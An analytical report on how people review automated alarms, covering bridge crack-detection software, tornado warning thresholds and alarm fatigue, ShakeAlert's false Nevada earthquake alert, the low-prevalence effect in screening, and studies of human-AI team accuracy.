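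State agencies are now developing such tools for real bridges. Iowa State University's *Automated Assessment of Defect in Bridge Structures* (2025) describes a system that combines drone photography with defect-detection software, and claims that such software can find damage more accurately and quickly than an inspector can. The curves above support that claim only for short cracks photographed close up. Several other states are funding software that would mark cracks on the display of an inspector's headset or tablet, with tests planned at the University of Kansas and on bridges in service, according to Caltrans, California's transportation department.

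Saving reviewers' time is a large part of the case for the software, but none of the trials with people measured the time spent on each image. At 20 seconds per image, a reviewer would need roughly 56 hours to check 10,000 photographs. If the software put false marks on 20% of them and the reviewer looked only at marked images, the work would take about 11 hours, plus a little for the real cracks. The 20% comes from photographs that all contained cracks, so the rate on ordinary steel could be quite different.

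Saving those 45 hours means that the reviewer would see none of the cracks that the software missed. The software marks a 50 mm crack 81% of the time, so if the reviewer confirms 95% of correctly marked cracks, the software and reviewer together find 77%. If an inspector instead searches the whole bridge, finding cracks at the Purdue rate of 62%, and then also checks the software's marks, they could together find about 91%, assuming that their misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same cracks, the total will be lower, but it won't fall below 77% as long as the inspector checks the marks just as carefully as the reviewer would. Kompanets and colleagues likewise conclude that the two methods work best together.

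Murata and colleagues favor a middle course, in which their software shows inspectors where to concentrate but the inspectors still do the close inspection and remain responsible for the result. But the software saves effort only if inspectors look less closely at the unmarked areas, for which they are just as responsible. Automation bias could lead them to check those areas even less closely than anyone intended. The team hasn't yet tested the arrangement with practicing inspectors in the field.

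### What the signature covers

The National Bridge Inspection Standards, the federal rules for American highway bridges, put a program manager in charge of each state's inspections and require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge during a routine inspection. The team leader normally signs the report. Experience and training can qualify someone as a team leader without a professional engineer's license, although states can add requirements such as an engineer's seal. After the Memphis closure, ARDOT's review recommended that a professional engineer be on site to supervise every inspection of a complex, heavy bridge. ARDOT's *Bridge Inspection Guidelines* (2026) set out which of the department's positions meet the federal requirements.

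An inspector's signature means that a qualified person searched the bridge in the required way and reported what they found. It has never guaranteed that the bridge has no cracks, since at the Purdue detection rate an inspector would almost certainly miss at least one crack on a bridge with ten. If software chose which images people looked at, no qualified person checked the rest. For those images, the signer is vouching for the software, its threshold and the distance from which the drone took the pictures.

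Engineers can reasonably vouch for a tool, as they do with ultrasonic probes, but only if someone has measured how often it misses cracks under similar conditions, which a vendor's per-pixel score doesn't show. Connor, one of the researchers behind the Purdue inspector tests, has since helped develop performance tests for inspection drones and urges bridge owners not to use untested technology.

Spot checks of the unmarked images are worth doing but can't replace such tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unmarked image in 1,000 shows a crack, a reviewer would have to look at about 3,000 of them and find none. On a bridge with 8,000 unmarked images, the software could still have missed several cracks even then. It makes more sense for a person to examine every image of the parts whose failure could bring the bridge down, whether or not the software marked it, and to sample the others.

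The inspection report should also record which parts of the bridge a person examined and which parts only software screened, along with the software's version and threshold. ARDOT's reports on the Memphis bridge did not even record which parts a person had examined.

Federal rules currently require an inspector to come within arm's length of any steel member in tension whose failure could cause a collapse. Caltrans notes that these rules would have to change before drones and software could take over that job. The Memphis girder was subject to the same kind of close inspection every year, so the rule protects a bridge only when the inspector gets that close and someone checks that they did.

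## Tornado and earthquake warnings

A tornado forecaster has minutes to decide whether to warn the public, whereas a bridge inspector who suspects a crack can usually go back for a second look. Earthquake warnings must go out within seconds, which is too little time for anyone to check them first.

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*. The service's records of warnings and tornadoes go back to 1986, far enough to show what happened when forecasters changed their threshold for issuing warnings.

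### How a forecaster decides

The National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch for counties where tornadoes may form. One of 122 local offices then decides whether a particular storm needs a warning. A forecaster there looks for signs of rotation on radar, which measures wind moving toward and away from it. The forecaster also receives reports from volunteer spotters and others on the ground.

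The forecaster may also consult ProbSevere, software from CIMSS, a research institute at the University of Wisconsin. It tracks storms in radar and satellite images and combines the images with data on the surrounding air. For each storm, it estimates the probability of a tornado, of hail at least an inch across and of gusts of at least 58 mph within the next hour. Its models are gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many simple rules learned from past storms. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) suggests using the probabilities to sort storms by urgency.

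Forecasters use judgment, not a fixed score, to decide whether to issue a tornado warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists what they weigh, including how storms usually develop, who lives in the storm's path, what kind of buildings they live in, and "gut or instinct". A forecaster who decides to warn outlines the area at risk and sets an end time, and the warning goes out through phones, broadcasters and sirens.

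Forecasters watch the radar themselves, so unlike reviewers who see only the software's alerts, they can warn about a storm that the software rates as harmless. But forecasters and the software rely largely on the same radar, so both may miss a weak tornado far from the nearest radar. Spotters are valuable because they can see tornadoes that the radar misses.

### What the official figures count

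Congress requires the National Weather Service to report three measures each year. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commerce Department's inspector general, lists the current goals and compares them with 12 years of results since fiscal year 2011.

| Measure | How the service calculates it | Current goal | Record since 2011 |
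|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Average share of each tornado's time on the ground that a warning covered | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| False alarm ratio | Share of warnings with no confirmed tornado | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |
| Lead time | Average notice for each minute of each tornado, with unwarned minutes counted as zero | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |

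The false alarm ratio is a false discovery rate, meaning the share of warnings that are false. If exactly 71% of 2,900 warnings a year are false, about 2,060 have no confirmed tornado and about 840 do.

The official average lead time for tornado warnings fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to 8 in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Warnings issued before the tornado came an average of about 16 minutes ahead in those later years. The official average is much lower mainly because it counts tornadoes that had no warning as zero, so it is easy to misread as the time people typically had to take shelter. Bewley and colleagues found the public definition of this measure inaccurate and recommended that NOAA reconsider it.

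The record of which tornadoes occurred comes from spotters and from damage surveys by the weather service's own offices. A tornado that crosses empty land at night may go unnoticed, in which case a warning for it counts as a false alarm and a failure to warn isn't counted as a miss. Surveyors also have more reason to look for damage where there was a warning, which probably makes the detection rate look somewhat better than it is.

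### The stricter threshold after 2011

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, applied the same definitions to every year from 1986 to 2016. They considered only how long before or after touchdown each warning came.

| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned while on the ground | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2% | 7.7% | 66.1% |
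| 2000 | 55.8% | 8.9% | 35.3% |
| 2011 | 70.1% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| 2012 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

Advance detection rose for most of this period, then fell by 20 percentage points in five years. The false alarm ratio also fell. Brooks and Correia attribute both declines mainly to a stricter threshold for issuing warnings. After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, official reviews called for fewer false alarms. Forecasters also shortened warnings from 45 minutes to about 30, which contributed to the drop in detection because some tornadoes formed after the warning had expired.

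A loss of skill would normally have increased both false alarms and misses. Brooks and Correia estimated d′, which measures how well a detector separates hazards from harmless cases. The years after 2011 lie on roughly the same ROC curve as the years just before, but at a stricter warning threshold. Performance had moved to a better curve in the early 1990s, when the service was installing new radar.

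The study also tested other explanations for the drop in detection. The mix of weak and violent tornadoes had hardly changed, and accounted for less than a tenth of the drop. Fewer large outbreaks could have made tornadoes harder to predict, but that should have raised the false alarm ratio. The comparison with severe thunderstorm warnings is the most convincing evidence, because the same forecasters issue both kinds of warning with the same radar. Thunderstorm warnings had not faced the same pressure over false alarms, and they changed little in 2012.

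### Was the trade worthwhile?

Brooks and Correia's model can be used to estimate what forecasters gave up to avoid false alarms. It assumes that one in ten of the storms that forecasters seriously consider produces a tornado. Take 1,000 such storms, 100 of them with tornadoes. Before 2012, forecasters warned in advance of about 65% of tornadoes, and about 75% of warnings were false. That means 65 tornadoes with warnings and 195 false alarms, and a d′ of about 1.17. (It also means a false positive rate of 22%, far below the 75% false alarm ratio.)

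If d′ stays the same and the threshold rises until forecasters warn of only 50 tornadoes, false alarms fall to about 109. The false alarm ratio falls only from 75% to 69%, but there are 86 fewer false alarms and 15 more missed tornadoes. The stricter threshold is worthwhile if missing a tornado is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That break-even figure depends on the one-in-ten share, which is a guess. It would be about 6.7 if the share were one in 20, and about 4 if it were one in five.

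Almost anyone would put the ratio far higher for a violent tornado. But the extra misses were mostly weak tornadoes, rated 0 or 1 on the 0-to-5 damage scale, and advance detection of stronger ones declined much less. A miss also does less harm if a warning follows while the tornado is still on the ground. The change could therefore have been reasonable, but Brooks and Correia knew of no research that had estimated these harms, so forecasters made it without knowing whether it would save lives.

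The agency had earlier accepted the opposite trade-off. When the service missed its false-alarm target in 2005, NOAA explained that surveys of emergency managers and the media had found a higher ratio "tolerable" if it brought better detection and longer lead times. The main change by 2012 was in which error people complained about, since the relative harm of misses and false alarms is unlikely to have reversed.

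The service may be unable to meet its current goals for both detection and false alarms just by moving the threshold. On the one-in-ten assumption, detecting 72% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 71% requires a d′ of about 1.4. Brooks and Correia estimated that the service's d′ was 1.0 to 1.35 in 2008–11. The true gap is smaller because the official detection rate gives some credit for late warnings, but it would help explain why the service has usually met one goal while missing the other. It would be more sensible to set a single goal for d′ and choose the threshold separately, using an estimate of costs. NOAA also has no official measure of whether warnings reduce deaths or economic losses, and Bewley and colleagues recommended that it develop one.

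### Forecasters with automated guidance

NOAA has tested automated guidance with working forecasters at its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma. *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) reports on one such experiment, part of a project to show threats as areas that move with the storm and carry a probability, instead of as fixed outlines.

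The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Improving the watch to warning space with PHI and WoFS* describes a version in which software supplies a storm's position, speed, direction and chance of producing each hazard. This saves the forecaster time and makes probabilities more consistent between forecasters. The laboratory stresses that the product doesn't replace the warning. Forecasters at several offices have since tried similar guidance during real storms and given the developers feedback.

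CIMSS says that ProbSevere makes forecasters more confident and helps them warn earlier. Both benefits are plausible, but forecasters can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and they can warn earlier by requiring less evidence. To show an improvement in skill, a trial would have to give forecasters the same recorded storms with and without the guidance, then compare both misses and false alarms. It would need many forecasters, because individuals differ in how readily they warn, and a round of testing in 2017 involved only nine.

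If the guidance improves forecasters' skill, the annual national results should also move to a better ROC curve, as they did when the new radar arrived.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The case for a stricter warning threshold depends largely on alarm fatigue. If each false alarm makes people slower to take shelter next time, it does harm beyond the half hour they spend in a basement.

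*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. It uses a regression to compare deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other influences, including tornado strength and the length of advance warning. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The result held when Simmons and Sutter calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

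This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the model didn't capture, such as how well people can see an approaching storm or how far they are from a solid building. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by similar amounts. They concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Even the best evidence for alarm fatigue therefore gives little support for a stricter warning threshold.

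Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues carried out 804 telephone interviews, asking people what they had done during a recent storm or warning. The interviews covered 17 events, each in a different county, and took place within a few weeks of the event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, and less likely to have sheltered in particular.

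Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people acted on a tornado alert. They analyzed about 4,000 responses to four online surveys in 12 southeastern states in 2016. The surveys asked whether people who had received an alert had then taken physical action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies.

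The table shows both sets of results as the change in the odds of acting when a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Study | Action | Change in odds | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Any protective action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Trainor and colleagues | Sheltering, compared with doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −23% |
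| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Any physical action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | Any physical action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

If 60% of people would otherwise act, an 18% fall in the odds reduces that to 55%. Both ranges from Lim and colleagues' surveys exclude a fall of that size, so small samples alone don't explain why the surveys didn't detect one.

### Why the studies disagree

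The most serious weakness in Trainor and colleagues' result is that everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio. The study has 804 people but only 17 counties, so anything else that differed between the 17 events could produce the pattern. The events included a violent tornado in Kansas and a tornado in the Bronx. People probably shelter more readily from a severe storm, but the regression does not include storm severity. The analysis also appears to treat the interviews as independent, which would make the ranges in the table too narrow. The response rate was 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the finding.

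Lim and colleagues covered many more counties and compared people within the same state. But they relied on memories that could be years old, and people may say they acted sensibly when they didn't. Almost everyone surveyed lived in a county with a high false alarm ratio. The county average was about 87%, and for about 30% of participants every warning in the county over five years had been false, so the surveys can't show how people would respond if most warnings were accurate. Lim and colleagues also counted collecting supplies as an action, so they could have missed a fall in sheltering.

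Both teams found that people don't know how often warnings are false. Nearly two thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio in most of the areas was above 50%. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated, on average, that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The perceived frequency didn't reliably follow the county's actual ratio in either study, and in Lim and colleagues' study the correlation was almost exactly zero.

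One reason is that nobody tells the public when a warning turns out to be false. Another is that people define "false alarm" differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what it meant, 41% described a forecast event that hadn't happened, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and others mentioned siren tests. Someone who hears of a funnel cloud that never touched down may well think the warning was right.

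People can't consciously discount warnings according to a false alarm ratio they don't know, which makes the simplest account of alarm fatigue doubtful. The actual ratio could still affect them in ways they can't report, for instance by giving them a habit of waiting to see what happens. It could also make local broadcasters less insistent. Or the ratio may have no effect, and the counties in the earlier studies may have differed in some other way.

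The evidence on the perceived false alarm ratio is no clearer. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, it didn't predict whether people acted. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising 0.8% for each percentage point in the perceived ratio. Perhaps people who take warnings seriously remember more of the false ones. Lim and colleagues also cite a study of students in Nebraska that found the opposite relationship.

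People's accounts of their own reactions are also mixed. After a false alarm, 58% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to follow the next warning, but 38% said they would second-guess it. They reported much more relief after the false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. Explaining why they hadn't acted, 1,341 people said they hadn't thought the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they hadn't believed the alert.

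Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning. That seems right for a storm that could produce a strong tornado, because the evidence for alarm fatigue among the public is too weak to justify missing one. But weak evidence of fatigue doesn't show that false alarms are harmless in any number, and laboratory experiments, where people receive many alerts in a short time, can measure the effect more directly. A better field test would use the 2012 change. If some offices cut false alarms much more than others, researchers could check whether people in the areas they serve became more likely to shelter.

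### Earthquake alerts without review

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, warns people of an earthquake that has already begun. Seismometers near the source detect the first waves. Software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, calculates how strongly the ground is likely to shake in each area, and sends alerts where the expected shaking exceeds a threshold. The alerts can arrive before the strongest shaking because they travel almost instantly, while seismic waves take several seconds to travel 10 miles. Scientists and emergency managers don't have time to approve the alerts before they are sent.

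Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, asked how accurate earthquake alerts could be if the system immediately knew an earthquake's final size and location. It would still make many errors, because the shaking at any one place typically differs from the estimate by a factor of about two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and counted the outcomes for a user who wanted an alert for shaking of at least 20% of the acceleration of gravity, which people would feel as very strong.

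Excluding earthquakes that caused neither an alert nor very strong shaking, 63% of the outcomes were misses, 25% were correct alerts and 12% were false alarms. Even this ideal system therefore detected only 28% of the cases of very strong shaking.

Misses are so common because small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones. With each step up in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times rarer, but the shaking at a given distance only about doubles. For every earthquake expected to produce 20%*g* at some spot, roughly ten are expected to produce 10%*g* there. Each of the ten has a 16% chance of shaking the spot at least twice as hard as expected. Those unlikely cases outnumber the few earthquakes predicted to be severe.

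The remedy is to send alerts even when the expected shaking is well below the damaging level. The table applies the cost rule from the first section to a user who suffers damage at 20%*g*.

| Expected shaking | Chance of 20%*g* or more | How many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20%*g* | 50% | 1 |
| 10%*g* | 16% | 5.3 |
| 5%*g* | 2.3% | 43 |

Someone who only has to get under a table might well accept the bottom row, but a factory that loses a day's production whenever it stops its machines might set its own threshold higher. In PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, Minson gives the example of slowing a train, which costs little and could prevent a deadly derailment. A user who suffers two damaging earthquakes in a decade would have an excellent chance of an alert for both, but would also get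 about four false alarms, a false discovery rate of 67%, which is close to the one for tornado warnings.

Most of these false alarms would follow a real earthquake that caused weaker shaking than expected. People who feel a tremor a few seconds after an alert may not regard the alert as false, so these errors probably damage trust less than a tornado warning followed by no tornado.

A real system also has to send alerts before an earthquake's final size is clear. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* describes simulations of how one of ShakeAlert's algorithms would have performed in the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. The algorithm could have sent an alert 4 seconds into the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, but its early estimate was only about magnitude 7 because it uses just the first few seconds of data. A low alert threshold also helps make up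 for such underestimates. If the threshold had been set at weak or light shaking, alerts would still have quickly reached large areas, and some places that then shook severely would have had up to 20 to 30 seconds' warning.

### The earthquake that never happened

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, that had not happened. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. A USGS geophysicist said this was probably the first time the agency had reported an entirely nonexistent earthquake, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

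Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that the USGS removed the event from its website within moments. The agency publicly canceled the alerts in a post on X at 8:45, according to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been Fake* (2025). That was 39 minutes after the alert, too late to affect what anyone did. California lawmakers demanded an explanation.

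The USGS's preliminary account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), traces the false alert to five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centers. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The software classified the five signals together as an earthquake, and the safeguards against false signals didn't prevent this. The USGS is changing how the software recognizes and handles false triggers, while trying to keep alerts as fast as before.

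Three of the five stations that agreed shared a single technical fault, so their agreement was weaker evidence than five independent readings would have been. The software could count stations that share a communications link as one when they all trigger at once. This would slow alerts only slightly in areas with many seismometers, but it could delay them more where nearly all the stations depend on the same link.

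ShakeAlert could also wait a little longer before alerting distant users. Unreviewed alerts, like the automatic signs on English motorways, make sense when they require little of people and a delay could be deadly. In a real earthquake, people in Dayton would need the alert at once, but the strongest waves would take more than a minute to reach San Francisco, nearly 200 miles away. In that time, the many seismometers in between could have shown that the ground wasn't moving. Waiting even 10 seconds for their readings would have only slightly shortened the Bay Area's warning of a real earthquake.

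## Experiments on people who review alarms

Earthquake alerts go out before anyone reviews them, but in most of the other cases a person decides whether an alert is real. In the first section's worked example, that person's accuracy was fixed at 95% for true alerts and 98% for false ones. In experiments, both rates change with how rare the hazard is, which errors the detector makes and how the work is arranged.

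### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

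Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets were rare (30% of trials or fewer, and usually 2% to 5%) with searches in which about half the trials had a target. When targets were rare, people in effect raised their threshold for reporting one. Their bias shifted by 1.8 standard deviations toward answering that nothing was there, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items (d′) didn't change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

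Raising the threshold can be reasonable. By the rule in the first section, someone who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should demand 99 times as much evidence at 1% prevalence as at 50%. Raising it becomes a problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a cancer or a gun.

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested expert mammogram readers in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. According to a summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who in these studies were radiologists and airport screeners.

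People are worst at finding the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people playing a screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A detector makes the reviewer's search easier by removing most of the harmless scans. In the worked example, hazards make up 0.01% of scans but 0.9% of alerts. Lowering the threshold undoes part of this benefit, because hazards then make up only 0.2% of alerts. The game's percentages are for single types of item, so they don't translate directly into a reviewer's miss rate, but they make it quite plausible that the reviewer's hit rate could fall from 95% to 80%, the drop that made the lower threshold a bad choice in the first section.

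Feedback can make the effect worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, telling people whether they were right after every trial enlarged the shift by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for reviewers who seldom learn whether a dismissed alert was real. But mammogram readers don't normally get feedback after each scan either, and they still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

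### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means attending to other things when it is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how many alerts are real, and reliance only on how often there is no hazard when the alarm is silent. A railroad analyst whose system never missed a failing bearing could safely ignore every bearing without an alert, even if the system gave many false alarms.

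Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

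The table combines the published response rates into totals for the three groups with alarms.

| Alarm | Failures the students reported | Normal trials wrongly reported as failures | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 7% | 0.4 s |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 30% | 1.7 s |
| Many misses | 96% | 18% | 0.4 s |

When an alarm often missed failures, students relied less on its silence but still responded to it as fast as those with the perfect alarm. They had to keep checking the gauge, and their joystick work suffered. False alarms weakened both students' reliance on silence and their response to alarms. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took four times as long to respond to a true one. They also did badly with the joystick before any alarm had sounded, even though their alarm never missed a failure. They monitored the gauge less accurately than students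 with no alarm at all (d′ of 2.0 against 3.0).

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. However, the alarm in their experiment sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so the students had few silent trials in which to relax, and each group had only eight people. The difference in joystick scores between the two groups with faulty alarms could also be due to chance.

The students accepted 35% of the false alarms. Dixon and colleagues treat this as low compliance because the students rejected the rest, but a reviewer who decides whether to send police would be far too compliant if they confirmed one false alert in three. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports or to stop looking when it reports nothing, may partly explain why the students accepted so many. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with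 computer support?*, call such over-reliance a recognized source of bad outcomes. The gauge was also hard to read, and even the group whose alarm never sounded falsely misreported 18% of normal trials. An unreliable alarm can evidently leave people both slow to act on true alerts and willing to accept false ones.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether misses or false alarms are worse. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights with alarms that were 60% reliable. They report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze to the system gauges and away from their other tasks. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.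 The answer probably depends on how many false alarms there are and how much work each takes to check, which can range from seconds for a person dismissing a picture of fog to half an hour for a police officer investigating an empty street.

### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

Software warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may soon come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five control facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with higher rates of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, nor did aircraft come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

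This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect. Controllers also watch the aircraft themselves and use the alert as a backup, whereas a reviewer who sees only what the software has flagged has no independent view. Controllers also have good reason to look at every alert when about half are real. The result may not apply to school gun detection, where fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts need police.

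Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers received for aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. This doesn't prove fatigue, because many of those alerts were very brief, and a controller may have seen that the conflict was resolving itself or may already have dealt with it.

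False alerts can also be far more common than in any of these studies. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. Controllers who see so few real alerts have little reason to expect the next one to be real. A study of how quickly these controllers respond to true alerts would be a much more demanding test of whether alarm fatigue occurs.

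### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or software. An agency that adds a reviewer usually expects the pair to do better than either would alone.

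That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the software, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the software was better, adding people worsened its results by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 69%.

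Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the software. This is plausible, since people made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations, but the pooled analysis doesn't test it. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because it sets them against the higher of two measured scores, people alone or software alone, and the higher score tends to have benefited from luck. This bias is probably too small to explain the losses where software was clearly better.

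Most public agencies can't rely on people alone to detect hazards. Nobody could watch the 7 million images a day that California's wildfire software processes, so agencies must either act on every alert or have someone review them. Review should help most where people judge the flagged items better than the software does. At Kenwood High School, the district's reviewers needed two minutes to see that there was no gun. As detectors improve, an agency should check that its reviewers still make decisions more accurate, because a reviewer who was once better than the software may start to overrule correct alerts.

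In experiments with newer AI models, people have often failed to catch the models' errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 1,886 questions, including some on factual accuracy and detecting deception. On questions where the model had low confidence, people alone were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. People who received help from the model reached 38.3%, but mostly by adopting its correct suggestions, and they seldom corrected it when it was wrong.

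*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a follow-up with 3,957 items, measured how much people could have improved on the AI's accuracy. On 12.7% of items, groups of people working without help were right and the AI was wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when they differed would therefore have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but no method of choosing worked consistently. People who received AI assistance also corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without it, because the assistance had made their judgment less independent.

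Assistance can also stop helping as people improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether AI output was factually accurate. Those working without assistance improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between two rounds of the study. Showing people evidence without the model's verdict, the most helpful form of assistance in earlier tests, then brought no measurable benefit.

Pairing people with AI can also improve results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who saw an AI model's recommendation before deciding how much stock to order outscored both people without the model and the model alone, beating the better of the two by 10%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview, cites a study in which AI assistance unpredictably helped some readers and made others worse. An average improvement across a team therefore doesn't show that every reviewer improved.

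### Security inspectors compared with software

Baggage screening is closer to the work of public agencies. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares inspectors' decisions with those of contraband-detection software on 33,819 images, using an experienced screener's judgment to decide which were right. By that standard, 8,627 images should have been rejected. The table's counts for the two combined rules were calculated from the published numbers.

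| Rule for rejecting a bag | Correct rejections (of 8,627) | False alarms | Share of rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector rejects it | 7,787 (90%) | 1,224 | 14% |
| Software rejects it | 8,288 (96%) | 4,952 | 37% |
| Both reject it | 7,448 (86%) | 479 | 6% |
| Either rejects it | 8,627 (100%) | 5,697 | 40% |

When an agency's reviewers check only the software's alerts, a hazard is detected only if both the software and a reviewer flag it. If the inspectors had reviewed only alerts and judged the same images the same way, they would have removed 90% of the software's false alarms, but less contraband would have been found than either the inspectors or the software found alone. The inspectors would never have seen the 339 bags that they caught and the software missed.

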